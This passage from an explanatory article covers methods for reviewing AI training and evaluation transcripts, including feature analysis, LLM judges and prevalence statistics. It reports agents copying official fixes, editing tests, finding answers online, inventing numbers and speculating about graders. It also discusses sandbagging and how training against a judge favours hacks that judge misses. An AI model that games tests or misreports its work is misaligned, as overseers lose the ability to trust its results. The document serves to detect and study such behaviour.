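| Less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 feature hypotheses improved accuracy, but only one of the six summary hypotheses did. Several of the hypotheses that didn't help had seemed plausible. The foreign-language hint raised the judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28. The researchers explain this drop by noting that several of the sampled pairs contained no foreign language.

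The figures for individual hypotheses are rough. With 277 answers spread over 18 hypotheses and two conditions, each accuracy figure is based on about eight answers, so one answer can change it by about 12 points. The published changes in accuracy also all use the same 48% baseline, although some pairs were surely harder than others. The study supports the general conclusion that a convincing hypothesis may not help anyone, but the ranking of hypotheses could easily change if the study were repeated.

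It also puts the summaries at a disadvantage. An agent that promises peace and then attacks does so over several turns, so a 250-token passage will rarely include both. A reviewer with the full transcripts might find the same hypothesis useful, but the study didn't test that.

In the last test, the researchers added ten of the hypotheses, with examples, as advice in the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as a gain of 14.2%. They describe ten games with the advice and ten without, and report a t-statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006). But that t-statistic fits 20 games in each condition. With ten, the published averages and spreads give about 2.06, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

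Yan and colleagues attribute all ten pieces of advice to the grouped features, but two of them, attacking Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. The agent received all the advice at once, so it is unclear which pieces helped. The experiment also had no control with equally long advice of another kind. Even a clear gain would show only that the behaviours can raise the score, as many reward hacks also can.

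### An early warning and an unexpected habit

Yan and colleagues also used the features to compare the successful run with the failed one. The two reward curves were indistinguishable until step 9, but from step 6 a simple classifier using 20 features could distinguish games from the two runs. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a random game from one run above a random game from the other) was at least 0.8 from step 6 and approached 1 after step 9.

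A single feature accounted for most of this. It tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the successful run learned to use and the failed run did not. Three steps of warning is useful in a run of 25. But the researchers already knew which run had failed, and with only two runs they couldn't tell how often such a difference would appear between two healthy ones. Once someone knows to look, counting successful calls to that tool would probably give the same warning.

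Another feature tracked duplicate messages, which grew more common in the successful run. This was unsurprising because each message earned 0.02, so fifty were worth as much as a supply centre. While investigating by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. The features for the two behaviours rose together, and a search for matching text confirmed both.

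Yan and colleagues interpret this as rewarded behaviour spreading to similar actions that earn no reward. OpenAI saw a comparable pattern in its models' mentions of goblins. The company rewarded playful language only under a "Nerdy" personality setting, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that setting.

The Diplomacy evidence is a correlation within one run, so other explanations remain possible. The agent may have become more repetitive in everything it wrote. Training also reinforces a whole rollout at once, so the reward for messages would also have reinforced diary entries in games with many messages. Repeating the run without the message bonus would help, because if duplicate diary entries still became more common, the bonus could not be the cause.

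The diary entries give reviewers a reason to look at more than the action that earns the reward. A fix that only blocks duplicate messages might leave the other habit in place.

### Attribute lists and the problem of many tests

A reviewer can ask a language model to suggest what to measure, instead of relying on features. Wong and colleagues published an open-source pipeline that does this in three stages.

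In the first stage, an agent compares rollouts from training runs with a control set and proposes attributes. Each attribute has a name, a description, guidance for scoring and the identifiers of the responses that suggested it. To keep the search focused, the researchers used rollouts from within 40 steps of the point where reward hacking began. In the second stage, the agent removes duplicates, then merges or drops attributes until the list is shorter than a chosen length. In the third, a cheaper model scores rollouts against every attribute, using samples taken every 10 steps within the same window. These samples cover up to nine points in time, enough to see whether an attribute appeared before or after the hacking.

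The attributes are often concrete. In the coding environment, they included importing a library inside a function, writing an introduction before the code, and defining a particular constant in capital letters. The researchers removed trivial or unreasonable attributes by hand. They present the list as a source of observations and don't claim it is complete.

They then tested whether each attribute correlated with an outcome, in their case whether a judge had classified the rollout correctly. Of the 80 attributes the pipeline produced, they removed 8 by hand, and 4 more had no defined correlation. Adding two simple text measures brought the total to 70 tests. At a threshold of p < 0.05, 37 passed, compared with the roughly 3.5 that would pass by chance if no attribute mattered.

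There are two common ways to correct for so many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 70 ≈ 0.0007, and keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The procedure then accepts the k smallest p-values, to keep the expected share of false results among them to at most 5%. All 37 attributes passed, and 26 also passed the Bonferroni correction. A reviewer who followed up all 37 could expect about two false leads, which is reasonable when the next step is only to read some transcripts.

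The p-value of 0.0033 in the hypothetical comparison of closing offers would be convincing if the reviewer had tested nothing else. With 70 attributes tested, it would fail the Bonferroni correction, but it would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least four other attributes had smaller p-values, because the threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.0036.

Neither correction accounts for dependence between rollouts from the same run, which Wong and colleagues warn makes their p-values approximate. Where several runs exist, checking whether an attribute rises in most of them is more convincing. The test can also be circular if a model proposes an attribute based on a difference in certain rollouts and a reviewer then tests for that difference in the same rollouts. Scoring a fresh sample avoids this. For example, the successful Diplomacy run contained 3,200 games, which would have left 2,300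 outside the main set for a second check.

### Choosing between the three methods

| Method | What it found | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each step | Strategy across a whole game, such as growing hostility to Germany | Wording and small habits |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Local patterns, such as royal titles, changes of language and self-correction | Plans that unfold over many messages, and patterns with no matching feature |
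| Attribute lists | The structure and phrasing of answers, such as prose before code | Anything the proposing model overlooks in its sample |

Summaries are probably the best starting point for long games or agent tasks, where the important change may be in strategy. Features are better for finding changes in style that nobody would mention in a summary. Once the reader has processed the text, the same features can also be reused for many comparisons, such as high reward against low reward. An attribute list is easier to check because each attribute has a written definition, but scoring it takes more model calls, and the version by Wong and colleagues requires knowing in advance when the hacking began.

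All three methods, when used to look for change, can miss a behaviour that was common at the first step and stayed common.

Once a discovery method such as a sparse autoencoder has suggested a specific behaviour, researchers have less reason to keep using it. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, points out that researchers can label the data directly after they have identified a concept. A text search was enough to find the duplicate messages and diary entries in Diplomacy.

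## Searching for a known behaviour and counting it

Once reviewers can name a behaviour, they usually need to find out how many rollouts contain it. A text search takes the least effort, and it works well when the behaviour always produces the same words. For example, a missing program nearly always produces the message "command not found", and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* includes a scanner that searches tool results for such messages.

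Other behaviour has no fixed wording. When the guide's researchers suspected that agents were declining security exercises, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but other clear refusals had no obvious keyword, and the wording varied between generations of models. A search can also cover the wrong part of the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) reviewed 6,390 attempts at security exercises. According to Mohl and colleagues, one model in that review refused about 30% of tasks through the tool for submitting answers, so a search of its ordinary messages could have missed those refusals.

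Database queries can narrow a search further. Transluce suggests filtering for failed runs before looking for faults in the environment. Later stages cannot recover cases that a filter drops. If a text search catches 60% of cases and a judge recognises 90% of those it reads, the two together catch 54%. Filters are fine for finding examples, but for a count the judge should also read a random sample of the transcripts the filter removed.

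### From "cheating" to a decision procedure

A judge needs a definition that it can apply the same way thousands of times, and "cheating" is too vague. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* describes how Docent helps a user write a more precise one. The user types a rough description of the behaviour, and an agent samples some transcripts, drafts a rubric (the judge's written instructions) and asks how to treat ambiguous cases. The user answers in ordinary language or labels examples that the judge got wrong, and the agent rewrites the rubric. When the user is satisfied, the judge applies the rubric to the whole collection, and filtering for matches gives a count.

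A rubric for cheating on coding tasks might end up with a procedure like this hypothetical one:

1. List every command that opened the project's history, a web page or a file outside the task.
2. If one of them returned the official fix, compare it with the submitted code. Label the rollout "copied" if they match in substance and "saw the answer" if they don't.
3. If the agent changed the supplied tests or the grader, label the rollout "tampering", even if the change had no effect. Ignore tests that the agent wrote itself.
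4. If neither label applies, answer "no match".

Reviewers spend most of their effort deciding such cases. The procedure counts agents that saw an answer separately from agents that used it, and a reviewer can report either number. Neither count depends on what the model was thinking. In evaluations, NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model is deceptive would need a different rubric.

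Transluce now reserves rubric refinement for people who already have rubrics and steers new users to analysis plans, but those users still have to settle the same ambiguities.

Two rubrics with the same name can measure different things. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and used Docent rubrics for several of the benchmarks, usually written as full decision trees. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the rubric for instruction violations flags answers that lack supporting evidence. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it flags final answers containing anything except valid Python. The judge found violations in 67% of failed AssistantBench runs and 10.5% of failed SciCode runs, but the difference doesn't show that agents followed instructions better on SciCode.

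The definition of a behaviour can also create a correlation with failure. The AssistantBench rubric for environmental barriers flags only runs that end without a final answer, and the flag was about 25 times as common in failures as in successes. Much of that gap probably comes from the rubric, since a run without an answer can hardly succeed.

### The seven steps

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* puts the whole process in order, with the refusals as its running example.

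| Step | What the researcher does | In the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asks a broad question and learns how the task and scoring work | Can we trust the scores on the security exercises? |
| 2. Prepare the transcripts | Builds a database and removes incomplete runs | 1,247 transcripts from four models |
| 3. Explore | Reads samples and tries simple searches | Some agents call key steps too dangerous |
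| 4. Refine the question | Names signals that a transcript can show | Do refusals explain the failures? |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Chooses what it reads, its labels and its instructions | Four labels, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
| 6. Validate it | Compares its labels with human ones | 400 labelled transcripts |
| 7. Use the results | Acts on flagged cases or analyses the counts | Compare models, or rerun refused tasks |

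The guide assumes that the transcripts already exist, as they do in a review of a training run.

### Designing the judge

The researcher first decides how much of a transcript the judge should read at once. Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs, so splitting a transcript helps when the evidence is in one place, such as a single failed command. Splitting doesn't work for refusals, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The guide's scanner therefore reads whole transcripts, and one of its labels covers partial refusals.

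A judge's yes-or-no answers seem to be more reliable than its counts, though the guide calls the evidence anecdotal. On numerical scales, models' answers sometimes cluster at a few values. An extra "other" label lets the judge label cases that the rubric doesn't cover.

Some judges continue the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, as happened in early tests of the refusal scanner. The prompt should therefore mark where the transcript begins and ends, and state that the judge's job is to grade it. Every rule about what counts as the behaviour belongs in the rubric, which the human labellers also use. If a rule appears only in the judge's prompt, the humans and the judge will apply different definitions.

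*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner for mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. It includes an instruction to separate ideas the model explored from conclusions the model reached. A judge for reward hacking needs a similar instruction, or it may flag a model that considered editing the tests but decided against it.

Judges also need information that may not be in the transcript. CAISI (2025) built a system to look for cheating in its own agent evaluations, and gave each judge the task's original score and, where available, the intended solution. CAISI reports that judges had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether an agent had succeeded. They also flagged legitimate solutions to security exercises, whose designers hide the answers in many different ways, and were much more reliable when they were given the intended solution. Most training environments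 have a reference solution or at least a set of tests, so a reviewer can often give judges similar information.

The guide recommends asking the judge for an explanation before the verdict, along with the relevant message numbers, because judges sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript.

The first draft of a judge's rules should flag too much, because it is easier to remove false alarms than to notice a kind of cheating that the judge never flags. CAISI began with crude rules, such as flagging any internet search or any success that differed from the expected solution. Three different models judged each transcript, and each rated its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. Their disagreements showed which rules were unclear. In the final system, CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence was at least 5.

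### Checking the judge against human labels

Three rates measure how well a judge detects a behaviour. Recall is the share of true cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of rollouts without the behaviour that it wrongly flags.

Flagged rollouts are easier to check because there are few of them and each comes with an explanation. Checking only these measures the judge's precision but not its recall, since the cases it missed are all among the rollouts it passed.

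Suppose a judge reads 10,000 rollouts and flags 100, of which 90 are hacks. A reviewer then reads a random 300 of the 9,900 rollouts the judge passed and finds 3 more hacks. Each rollout in that sample represents 33 passed rollouts, so the judge probably missed about 99 hacks in all, which puts its recall at about 90 / 189, or 48%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three missed hacks. Counting only the hacks found in the reviewed rollouts, without scaling up the sample, would overstate recall as 90 / 93, or 97%.

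The labelled set should also be new to the judge. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and tested them on 742 others. Where a benchmark appeared in both sets, they used different tasks in each. In a training run, all rollouts of the same prompt should likewise go in the same set, because a judge tuned on some of them has in effect been tuned on the rest. Real violations were so rare that they planted artificial ones for development but kept these out of the final test. One weakness is that the human reviewers of the test set were not blind to the scanners' output. The scanners found verified faults in five widely used benchmarks but missed other faults, and their performance varied substantially between benchmarks, types of fault and judge models.

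The refusal scanner's published result is harder to interpret. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998 on the yes-or-no question and chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so a high score is plausible. However, a researcher on the project labelled the validation set, and the team then used errors on that set to improve the rubric and retested the scanner on the same set. Any score from the second test would overstate the scanner's accuracy. The guide also names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the validated model. This matters because each judge model needs its own validation, and *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* reports that the choice of model "proved consequential".

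Low recall also makes a scan that flags nothing less reassuring. Mohl and colleagues cautiously assume that their scanners have 50% recall. At that rate, researchers need about 120 transcripts without a flag to rule out a flaw that occurs in 5% of transcripts.

### From flags to prevalence

The share of rollouts that a judge flags can differ greatly from the true prevalence of a rare behaviour. Suppose that 0.1% of 100,000 rollouts contain a hack, and that the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The judge would flag about 90 of the 100 rollouts with a hack and about 999 of the 99,900 without one, so the flagged share would be about 1.1%, roughly 11 times the true prevalence.

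| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hack | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are true, a precision of 8.3%. The judge wrongly flags only 1% of the honest rollouts, but honest rollouts outnumber hacks 999 to 1. A reviewer who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would put it at 1.09%, almost eleven times too high.

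The error rates make it possible to correct this. Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The flagged share q consists of true and false flags:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%, the true value.

A small error in f can greatly change the corrected estimate. Suppose the reviewer believes the false-positive rate is 1%, but it is really 1.1%. The judge now flags 1,189 rollouts, and the corrected estimate is (0.01189 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.21%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point has roughly doubled the estimate. If the true rate is 1% but the reviewer subtracts 1.1%, the judge flags 1,089 rollouts and the estimated prevalence is slightly below zero.

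Measuring f that precisely takes many labels. If a judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 honest rollouts, the 95% range for f runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Narrowing that range to 0.1 percentage points either way would take about 38,000 labelled honest rollouts. Even if f were known exactly, chance variation in the number of false flags would leave a range of about 30 to 170 for the estimated number of hacks.

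The correction works well for common behaviour. At a prevalence of 10%, the same mistake about f changes the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. When the behaviour is rare, it is better to have people read the flagged rollouts, or a random sample of them, and count the true cases. Dividing the 90 confirmed hacks by the recall of 0.9 gives 100, and the false-positive rate no longer matters. The estimate still depends on recall, but less sharply. If the judge caught only 60% of hacks, the estimate would be 150.

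A second judge can shorten the list of flags first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 hacks and only about 10 of the 999 false flags. In practice, two language models will often misjudge the same rollouts, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

The false-positive rate can also change during training. If honest solutions become longer or stranger and f drifts from 1% to 1.1%, the corrected prevalence will seem to double even though the model hacks no more than before. This is another reason to validate a judge on late rollouts as well as early ones. Using a judge's verdict as a training penalty can also make the judge a less reliable measure, because training then favours hacks the judge misses.

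Some flagged behaviour may be unrelated to the flaw under study. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that a control model trained without the flawed reward also produces some outputs that meet the definition of a hack. Counting the behaviour in a control run, or at least in the starting model, shows how much training added.

### What audits of agent evaluations found

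In 2025, CAISI searched evaluations that it had already run for other purposes. On Cybench, the judges found four cases in which an agent solved a security exercise by finding the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, each model attempted 498 tasks once. In two cases, o3 looked up newer versions of the code, and on five tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with changes that wouldn't work as real fixes.

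CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability, had weaker grading. One of its exercises requires the agent to make a server unresponsive by sending it a specially built request. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until it overwhelmed the server, and the grader accepted this. On CAISI's version of the benchmark, several models found such loopholes, often on the same tasks.

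Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison guessed at a Cybench answer at least once, and none of the guesses were right. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files eight times, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. Counting only successful hacks would miss all of these attempts.

People checked every successful case that CAISI reported, so few of those are likely to be false. CAISI published no recall figure and acknowledges that its tool may have missed some cases, so the counts are best read as minimums. They also apply only to the models tested. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 look at later changes in a project's history but never at the official fix, whereas Mohl and colleagues later found Claude Sonnet 4.6 copying an official fix. CAISI's follow-up, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, introduces the joint guide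 and Inspect Scout but gives no new counts.

Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 1,634 transcripts from three of their benchmarks. They report eight AssistantBench cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. In at least two, the agent carried on without using the answer, so the count depends on whether the rubric covers seeing an answer or only copying it. On CORE-Bench, some agents gave up on reproducing an experiment and wrote plausible numbers into the code. In a separate check of TAU-bench, a customer service test, the researchers found that an agent supplied with the benchmark had real test examples in its prompt, and they discarded its results.

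Their validation covers only flagged runs. Human reviewers agreed with 87% of 49 flags for one rubric, 94% of 36 for another and all 31 for a third. As the researchers explain, false negatives are much harder to check in long transcripts, so the study has no figure for recall. The three validated rubrics cover instruction-following and whether agents verified their work. None covers cheating, so the precision of the study's most striking findings is also unknown. For one rubric, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed well (a kappa of 0.82), but both could be wrong about the same runs.

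An audit of transcripts can also miss faults in the surrounding software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three further errors in this leaderboard, which its maintainers reproduced and disclosed.

### Judges on MALT and other labelled transcripts

To measure recall properly, researchers need transcripts whose labels they already know. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides some. METR had begun to use judges on its own evaluations but had no reliable labels to test them against, so its staff reviewed agent transcripts by hand. The set includes reward hacking, sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability) and many ordinary runs for comparison. The bad behaviour includes both naturally occurring and prompted examples.

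*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive judges on MALT and five other sets, without training the judges for the task. The table shows the five judges that judged all six sets. TRACE, which the researchers grouped with MALT, contains coding tasks with simulated tool use. The other sets mostly contain shorter examples.

| Judge | Accuracy on the other four sets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
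|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

For the first four judges, recall was 25 to 28 points lower on MALT and TRACE, so most of the extra errors were missed hacks. Quan and colleagues caution that the sets differ in length, format, types of hack and quality of labels, so the drop may not be due to long tool use. MALT may not be harder than TRACE. The paper gives separate results only for a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, which did better on MALT (AUC 0.881) than on TRACE (0.716).

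Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts over 32,000 tokens, so these results omit MALT's longest transcripts. Their totals imply that all 153 exclusions came from MALT, more than a quarter of the 572 transcripts they had selected from it. Many training runs produce agent rollouts this long.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge would perform on rare behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 93.4% of the time across all six sets and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses. If that false-positive rate held in a run where 0.1% of rollouts contained hacks, it would produce about 2,200 false flags per 100,000 rollouts. Even if the judge caught every hack, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

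Results depend on which parts of the transcript the judge reads, as well as on the judge itself. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the AUC of Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but that of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. When Qwen 3.5 Flash first picked out suspicious excerpts and then graded only those, its AUC fell only slightly, to 0.958, but it fell to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts. Reviewers who trim transcripts to save money should validate the judge on trimmed ones.

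Training a judge on labelled hacks helps unevenly. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on all but one of the sets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each set. Its average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but its AUC on one set fell by 0.14.

Results for a larger judge also vary with the tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, reports that GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of other attempts. In METR's setting, a judge missed the same share but wrongly flagged 4.6%. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5, so a judge with the error rates from METR's setting would correctly flag about 15 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs. All the hacks that GPT-5 missed in *EvilGenie* were ambiguous cases, so the misses may be due as much to the definition of a hack as to the judge.

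Newer and stronger judges still often fail to identify where a hack occurs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted artificial hacking commands into 169 agent trajectories and asked judges to name the exact commands. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an average F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the inserted commands on average, but only 55% of those it named were correct. These scores suggest that a reader should look beyond the messages a judge cites. They don't show that the judges would miss a third of hacked rollouts, because naming the exact command is harder than deciding whether a rollout contains a hack.

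The choice of honest examples affects the result too. If most of them are successes, a judge might do well on a labelled set simply by flagging every failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) avoids this by comparing attempted exploits with honest failures and reporting false alarms separately for failures and successes. Its main finding is that a more capable judge is better at telling attempted exploits from honest failures. On hard training tasks most rollouts fail honestly, so the false alarm rate on failures will largely determine how many flags are wrong.

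## How much human attention the work takes

Summaries and judges reduce the reading, but people still have to confirm flags, check some of the rollouts the judge passed and settle disputed cases. A team planning a review needs to know how many hours to set aside. Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with its models, contain some of the few published figures on this from a large developer.

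### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

In May 2025, Anthropic used Clio and Docent to review a sample of Claude Opus 4's behaviour in training. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and, later, Claude Sonnet 5 also included a section on training data. The cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, published less than two months apart, give enough numbers for a comparison.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
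|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts summarised | Several hundred thousand, from much of training | About 1.5 million, from the final phase |
| Summarising model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Share of training transcripts screened automatically | "A significant fraction" | 15% |
| Transcripts that experts inspected | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds |
| Expert time | Over a hundred hours | Many person-days |

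The last two rows cover the whole alignment assessment, which includes many tests unrelated to training, so the training reviews took only part of that time.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 recursively summarise the transcripts and rate every summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. For Opus 5, Anthropic used similar tools to find recurring behaviour and rare but notable behaviour across thousands of environments. Various Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked their noteworthy claims.

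Machine reading increased severalfold between the two cards, but there is no sign that human reading also increased. A hundred hours is 12.5 eight-hour days, so "many person-days" could well describe the same amount of work.

If the experts working on Opus 4.8 had spent a hundred hours just reading 1,000 transcripts, they would have had six minutes for each, enough for about 1,400 words at an ordinary reading speed. Either many of the transcripts were short, or the experts read only parts of them, or the total was well above a hundred hours.

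The researchers can't have read all 300,000 summaries either. At 100 words each (a guess, since the card gives no length), the summaries would take about 2,100 hours to read. The researchers presumably read the higher-level summaries and the ones Opus 4.7 had rated most concerning, so what they saw depended heavily on the model's ranking.

The two reviews also covered different parts of training. A sample from the final phase is closer to the model that users will get, which suits Anthropic's stated purpose of learning what to watch for in real use. It is less useful for finding out when a habit began, and it comes too late to fix most of the environments that produced it. Zarov and colleagues, who audited every one to three days, were mainly trying to fix environments during the run. A team with that aim needs reviewers throughout the run, even if the total hours are the same.

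### Grader speculation in 0.1% of episodes

The most notable finding about Opus 4.8 was that it increasingly mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the stated intent of the task. Anthropic lists four forms:

- choosing what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch
- working out the scoring formula by trying candidate functions against a stated baseline score, then optimising for that formula
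- presenting an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or had never derived, because of what it assumed about the grader
- speculating that the task "might be a trap" to catch a particular behaviour

These four behaviours differ a lot in seriousness. Reconstructing the scoring formula and optimising for it is close to a reward hack under most definitions, but wondering about a trap may not change what the model does. A single rate for all four is therefore a poor measure of how often the model cheated.

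Because only 0.1% of episodes contained a case, someone who read 300 at random would have had a 26% chance of seeing at least one. But 0.1% of several hundred thousand episodes is several hundred cases, which is enough for a researcher to recognise a pattern and sort the cases into types.

The rate is probably accurate only to an order of magnitude. It depends on what the summaries mentioned, and a summary of a long coding session could easily leave out one line of speculation in the model's reasoning. The claim that the behaviour had increased is weaker still, because Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with what it had "anecdotally" found in earlier models. Running the same tool over saved transcripts from Opus 4.7 could have given the company a second rate for comparison.

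Anthropic calls the trend concerning because the model may be prioritising looking successful over succeeding, but reports that it didn't lead to more unwanted outward behaviour. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The resulting review included the objection that no evaluation specifically tests for gaming of training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

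The Opus 5 review found a related problem in which the model gave a confident answer that its reasoning couldn't support, mostly in mathematics. On a cube-folding puzzle, it reasoned that the typical answer was B, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. More rarely, it submitted a different answer from the one it had reached. Asked how likely some code was to compile, it settled on 0.85 several times, then submitted 0.82 without giving a reason. Anthropic describes a "surprising number" of these cases but gives no rate, so readers can't tell whether the problem is more or less common than grader speculation was in Opus 4.8.

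### What the cards leave out

Readers could judge these reviews better if they knew how many rollouts the training run produced, how many hours people spent on the training review alone, how the company chose its sample, and how accurate the summarising tool is.

The Opus 5 card comes closest to giving the total number of rollouts. The run produced about 10 million if the 1.5 million summarised episodes were the same set as the 15% of transcripts that Anthropic screened, but the card doesn't say whether they were.

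A report can state its sampling rule in a few words, and without it readers can't tell whether a rate such as 0.1% estimates prevalence directly or needs reweighting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's card for that model describes a random sample of 1,000 evaluation transcripts, graded by a model. If a behaviour doesn't appear in such a sample, its prevalence is probably below 0.3%, provided the grader would have recognised it.

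It is also hard to tell how strong the evidence is from the 400 Opus 5 transcripts that models read in full. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 often added fixes, tests and files that nobody had asked for, and that in every episode read in full it disclosed what it had added, though sometimes only partially. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 400 transcripts contained such additions. If only 40 did, the true share of undisclosed additions could still be as high as 7%, compared with about 0.7% if all 400 did. The training also covered thousands of environments, so most of them can't have had a transcript in the set.

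None of this makes the cards unusually secretive. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading posted on LessWrong, calls that card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

Anthropic has since begun to publish more between system cards. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company presents as part of an effort to release findings more often, describes four kinds of unintended action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic drew on monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 and Claude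 Fable 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If models increasingly recognise tests, developers will have more reason to read transcripts of what the models do outside them.

### What other developers publish

Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's system cards much thinner than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, he calls that model's card "stingy" by comparison and doubts that its tests would detect a new alignment problem. This is one commentator's opinion of the card as a whole, and it doesn't establish how much OpenAI reads internally.

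OpenAI's tests showed a rise in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human. The company thought false positives might explain the rise and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replies that a developer without time to investigate has to assume the worst until it finds the time. For a training review with too few readers, that would mean reporting unread flags as possible cases rather than leaving them out of the count. This can greatly overstate how common a rare behaviour is, because most flags may be false, but it gives the team a reason to read them.

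Developers of open models sometimes publish more about the process. The *MiMo-V2.6* report mentions regular audits, while Zarov and colleagues give the interval between audits, the number of sessions in each round and the number of fixes that followed. The number of fixes is especially useful because a developer could have a model summarise a million transcripts and change nothing as a result.

### How long the reading takes

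A 50,000-token transcript from the Diplomacy games that Yan and colleagues studied contains about 37,500 English words. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for silently reading non-fiction, it takes about 2.6 hours to read. One of their two runs produced 3,200 games, so reading them all once would take about 8,400 hours, or more than four years at 40 hours a week.

A model can do the same reading for about $1,300. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The run contains 160 million tokens, so the input costs $1,280. If the model writes 300 tokens about each game, the output adds about $38.

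| Way of reading one run of 3,200 games | Human time | Model cost for input |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every game | 8,400 hours | None |
| A person reads a 10,000-token summary of each game | 1,680 hours | $1,280 |
| A person reads a 100-word summary of each game | 22 hours | $1,280 |
| A person reads one 10,000-token summary for each of the 25 training steps | 13 hours | $1,280 or more |

The summaries in the second and fourth rows are the same lengths as the ones Yan and colleagues made. At the listed price, writing a 10,000-token summary of each of 3,200 games would cost another $1,280. The step summaries need at least one more layer of model calls, which costs relatively little.

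Assuming a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, a complete human reading would cost about $840,000, over 600 times as much as having the model do it. Yan and colleagues spent about $30,000 on training. A project of that size could not pay people to read everything, but it could afford to have a strong model do so once.

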